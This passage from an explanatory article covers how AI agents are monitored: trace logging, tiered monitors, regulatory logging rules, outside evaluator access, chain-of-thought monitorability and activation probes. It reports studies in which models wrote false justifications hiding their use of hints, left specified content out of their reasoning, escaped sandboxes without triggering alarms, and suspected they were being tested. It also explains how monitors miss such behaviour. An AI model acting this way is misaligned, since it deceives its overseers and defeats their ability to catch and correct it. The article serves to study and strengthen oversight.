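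Vendors also introduce differences. Sentry presents the conventions as an open standard, but its guide uses `gen_ai.request` for model calls that programmers record by hand, and its automatic recording may use `gen_ai.chat`. The official operation name for the calls in the table is `chat`. The shop can translate incoming traces into a stable format, as it does with tool calls.

### Storing and reading the records

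Recording the text can take a surprising amount of space because the harness sends the whole conversation back to the model at every call. A trace that stores each call's full input therefore stores the early messages many times. If each of *n* calls adds *m* tokens to the conversation, the stored inputs come to

*m*(1 + 2 + … + *n*) = *mn*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens.

If an agent makes 100 calls and each adds 500 tokens, the conversation reaches 50,000 tokens, but recording all of it so far at every call takes about 2.5 million tokens, or roughly 10 megabytes. A harness can avoid most of this by storing each message once and putting a reference in the trace. The shop's short sessions would need very little storage either way, but the savings would be noticeable for a company with thousands of long-running agents.

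Reading the records is the harder problem. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend that companies monitor high-stakes agents more closely and borrow methods from network security, where engineers may log only one packet in 1,000. The shop could use a sample like that to estimate how often its agent is rude, but the sample would almost certainly miss the one email that exposed the payroll file.

Running a light check on everything, then a more computationally intensive check on whatever looks suspicious, works better for rare events. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic reduced the extra computation for its safety classifiers from 23% to about 1% in this way. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes a similar arrangement for OpenAI's own agents, in which a lightweight screen flags suspicious activity, a model reviews the flagged cases, and another agent investigates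 whatever still looks wrong. OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that passed the screen. This sample helps find recurring gaps, but if the screen always missed one kind of violation, it would take 14 violations for the reviewer to have a better than 50% chance of seeing at least one.

Reviews also take time. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) covers a study by the University of Oxford and SaferAI, based on AI companies' public disclosures. OpenAI's monitor covered about 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic, but its reviews arrived about half an hour after the activity. At Anthropic, automated layers filtered the material, and people read roughly thirty summaries a week. A warning may therefore arrive after a colleague has merged the agent's code into the company's software. With a half-hour delay, the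 shop could still apologise promptly for a bad email, but it couldn't stop the email from being sent.

### Records for regulators and outside assessors

The EU AI Act will require high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The companies that supply and use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for one group of high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for another, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). An agent that only answers customers' emails would probably not count as high-risk.

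The Act also requires suppliers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data after release. *Monitoring AI Systems In Production* (Gauci, 2026) cites a US National Institute of Standards and Technology report that found no validated methods or agreed metrics for monitoring AI systems in use. A company can therefore keep complete logs and still not know how to tell from them whether its system is getting worse.

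Outside assessors of AI developers need more than logs, because a trace records what an agent did in one run but can't establish what it would do in slightly different circumstances. In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, made a proposal about independent experiments on unreleased models. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes the proposal as saying that assessors should "ideally have codebase and infrastructure access comparable to" that of an employee who studies similar questions, including access to the training code and the company's simulation tools. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR also asked for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

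Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like" access for a METR team the next day. Reuters reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto the findings. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. OpenAI announced its own arrangements in November and acknowledged that METR's assessment there would be narrower than METR had proposed.

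Investigators with access to an agent's records may still have too many to read themselves. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days on site. According to Mother Jones, they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgement and reliability much worse than a human researcher's.

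### Written reasoning as an interface

A model's written reasoning, often called its chain of thought, is ordinary text that the model produces before an answer or a tool call. A contract can require every tool call to include a non-empty text field for this reasoning, but it cannot guarantee that the text reflects the computation behind the action.

Suppose the shop's agent refunds a customer and writes that her parcel arrived ten days late. The delay may have caused the refund. Or the model may have responded to her threat to post a bad review, then written about the delay because refunds are usually explained that way. The monitor receives the same text and tool call in both cases, so by Ferrando's condition on observations it can't judge both correctly. Some providers also give their customers only a summary of the reasoning, so what the monitor reads also depends on how another model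 summarized it.

The text can still be good evidence. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token it produces, so on a hard problem it may have to write down intermediate results to use them. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak and colleagues described this kind of reasoning as a rare chance to look for intent to misbehave. They expected such monitoring to miss some misbehaviour, as every known method does, and warned that the chance might not last.

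### Measuring monitorability

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, published its *Technical primer* in December 2026. The primer defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other available evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. This covers ordinary mistakes as well as unauthorised actions. UK AISI's companion article, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), defines monitorability more narrowly, as the extent to which monitors can catch a particular system.

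Under either definition, a score depends on the monitor as well as the agent. If the shop switched to a better monitor, its agent would become easier to catch even though the agent hadn't changed. METR (2026) wants such measurements partly for this reason, because they could help a company decide how much and what kind of monitoring a powerful agent needs.

Early tests measured whether models mention what influenced their answers. In April 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave two models test questions with hints. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). When the researchers rewarded the models for wrong answers that followed the hints, the models often wrote false justifications without mentioning that they had used the hints.

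These percentages may understate how informative the text is. Exame also describes a 2026 paper in which Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava found that a hint can shape the written steps even if the model never mentions it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the mention test were faithful by other measures.

A monitor may not need a faithful account anyway, as long as the text helps it notice the problem. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a research paper from OpenAI, tests this more directly. *Monitoring Monitorability* proposes three types of test:

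- In an intervention test, researchers change something, such as adding a hint, and see whether a monitor can detect the effect on the model's behaviour.
- In a process test, the monitor has to work out how the model reached its answer.
- In an outcome-property test, the monitor looks for a property of the result, for example that a program only pretends to solve the problem.

Monitors that read the reasoning did better than monitors that read only the actions, and longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. The researchers also found that a smaller model that reasons for longer could match the ability of a larger one that reasons briefly and be easier to monitor, but it cost more to run. Asking the model follow-up questions and giving the monitor the model's reasoning in response also helped. The shop could try this by asking its agent which entry in the order record justified a refund.

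A later test by UK AISI had the opposite result. In a security simulation, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. Exame reports that GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of the violations when it read only the actions and 51% when it also read the full reasoning. OpenAI's published account doesn't give the number of records or explain the result, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The two models belong to the same family and may share blind spots. OpenAI had temporarily asked UK AISI to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models, which UK AISI says made the evaluation less effective.

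The agent's explanations may also have swayed the monitor's judgment. In the study covered by Help Net Security, human reviewers of an agent's code likewise tend to accept the agent's own account of what it did and why. The shop could guard against this by having its monitor judge each action first without the reasoning and then with it, and by following the stricter verdict. The reasoning could then raise suspicion but not remove it, though there would be more false alarms.

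### Signs of decline in 2026

Written reasoning becomes less useful to a monitor if models can solve hard problems without it. UK AISI measured this by giving models mathematics problems without letting them write out their working. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, says that GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model. Many of the shop's tasks would take a person less than 40 minutes, although a mathematics problem and a refund decision may require different abilities.

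It also matters whether models can control their written reasoning. A study published in March 2026 by OpenAI and several universities gave 13 models tasks with an instruction about the reasoning, such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in it. The models rarely complied. The highest success rate was 36.1% according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* but 15.4% according to Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*. The two articles also give different numbers of tasks, but both give 0.1% as the lowest success rate. Models had more control over their final answers than over their reasoning. Longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning both reduced control over the reasoning.

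OpenAI regarded the low scores as good news for safety, but the scores were soon out of date. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor through its reasoning than its predecessor, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. UK AISI likewise found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, though they still struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words. The models it tested had explicit instructions to leave the content out, and UK AISI has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

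Monitors that read only actions have also become less effective. In one simulation with weak protections, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts to leave a sandbox succeeded without an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, so about 16% of all its runs ended in an undetected escape. 凤凰网科技 reports that UK AISI tested a pre-release version without its safeguards, and that the monitor caught almost every attempt that required the most complicated actions.

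UK AISI had anticipated some of this decline. Its May report, based on 25 expert interviews and a literature review, set out how oversight could deteriorate. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties monitoring depends on were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

In all these tests, models may notice that they are being tested. In a November study by OpenAI, six models wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model. In the real coding sessions examined, the range was 4.6% to 23.5%. If the suspicion changes what a model writes or does, its test score may be a poor guide to how easy it is to monitor in real use.

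### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

Training can also make the reasoning less informative. In reinforcement learning, rewards come from a grader, which may be a program or another model. If the grader reads the reasoning and penalizes suspicious passages, the model can improve its score by stopping the bad behaviour or merely by leaving those passages out. Developers who want to preserve the reasoning as evidence therefore show the grader only the actions and the final answer.

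Some researchers think that grading each step of a model's reasoning could make models safer than grading only the result. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges that this method might be the right choice even if it makes the reasoning harder to monitor. It also warns that commercial pressure could lead developers to give up readable reasoning.

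Hiding the reasoning from the grader doesn't fully shield it from training either, because the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training on the answer changes both. The shop can't check how its provider arranged the grading, but an outside assessor with access to the training code could, which is one good argument for the access METR requested.

### Readings of internal activations

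A monitor can avoid relying on the model's own account by reading its activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that a developer trains on activations from labelled examples. A simple probe calculates

*s* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*),

where *h* is a list of perhaps several thousand activations from one layer of the model, *w* and *b* are numbers learned from the examples, and σ squeezes the result into a score between 0 and 1. A high score might mean that the current text resembles earlier cases of deception.

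OpenAI uses probes for the first screen in its monitoring system because they take little compute, and it accepts some false alarms to catch more problems. NDTV Profit notes that OpenAI's most advanced training runs and its internal coding traffic skip this screen and go to the model that reviews reasoning and tool use.

A probe depends on the particular weights of the model it was trained on. After that model is retrained, *h* may have the same number of entries, but the pattern that *w* picks out may no longer be related to deception. The probe will still return a score between 0 and 1, much as the digit model returns a digit for a badly scaled image. A developer therefore has to test the probe again on labelled examples from the new model, and probably retrain it. The shop can't do this with a model it rents over the internet, because the provider doesn't send it the activations. It could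 with an open model on its own machines, but it would need a new set of good and bad replies every time the model changed.
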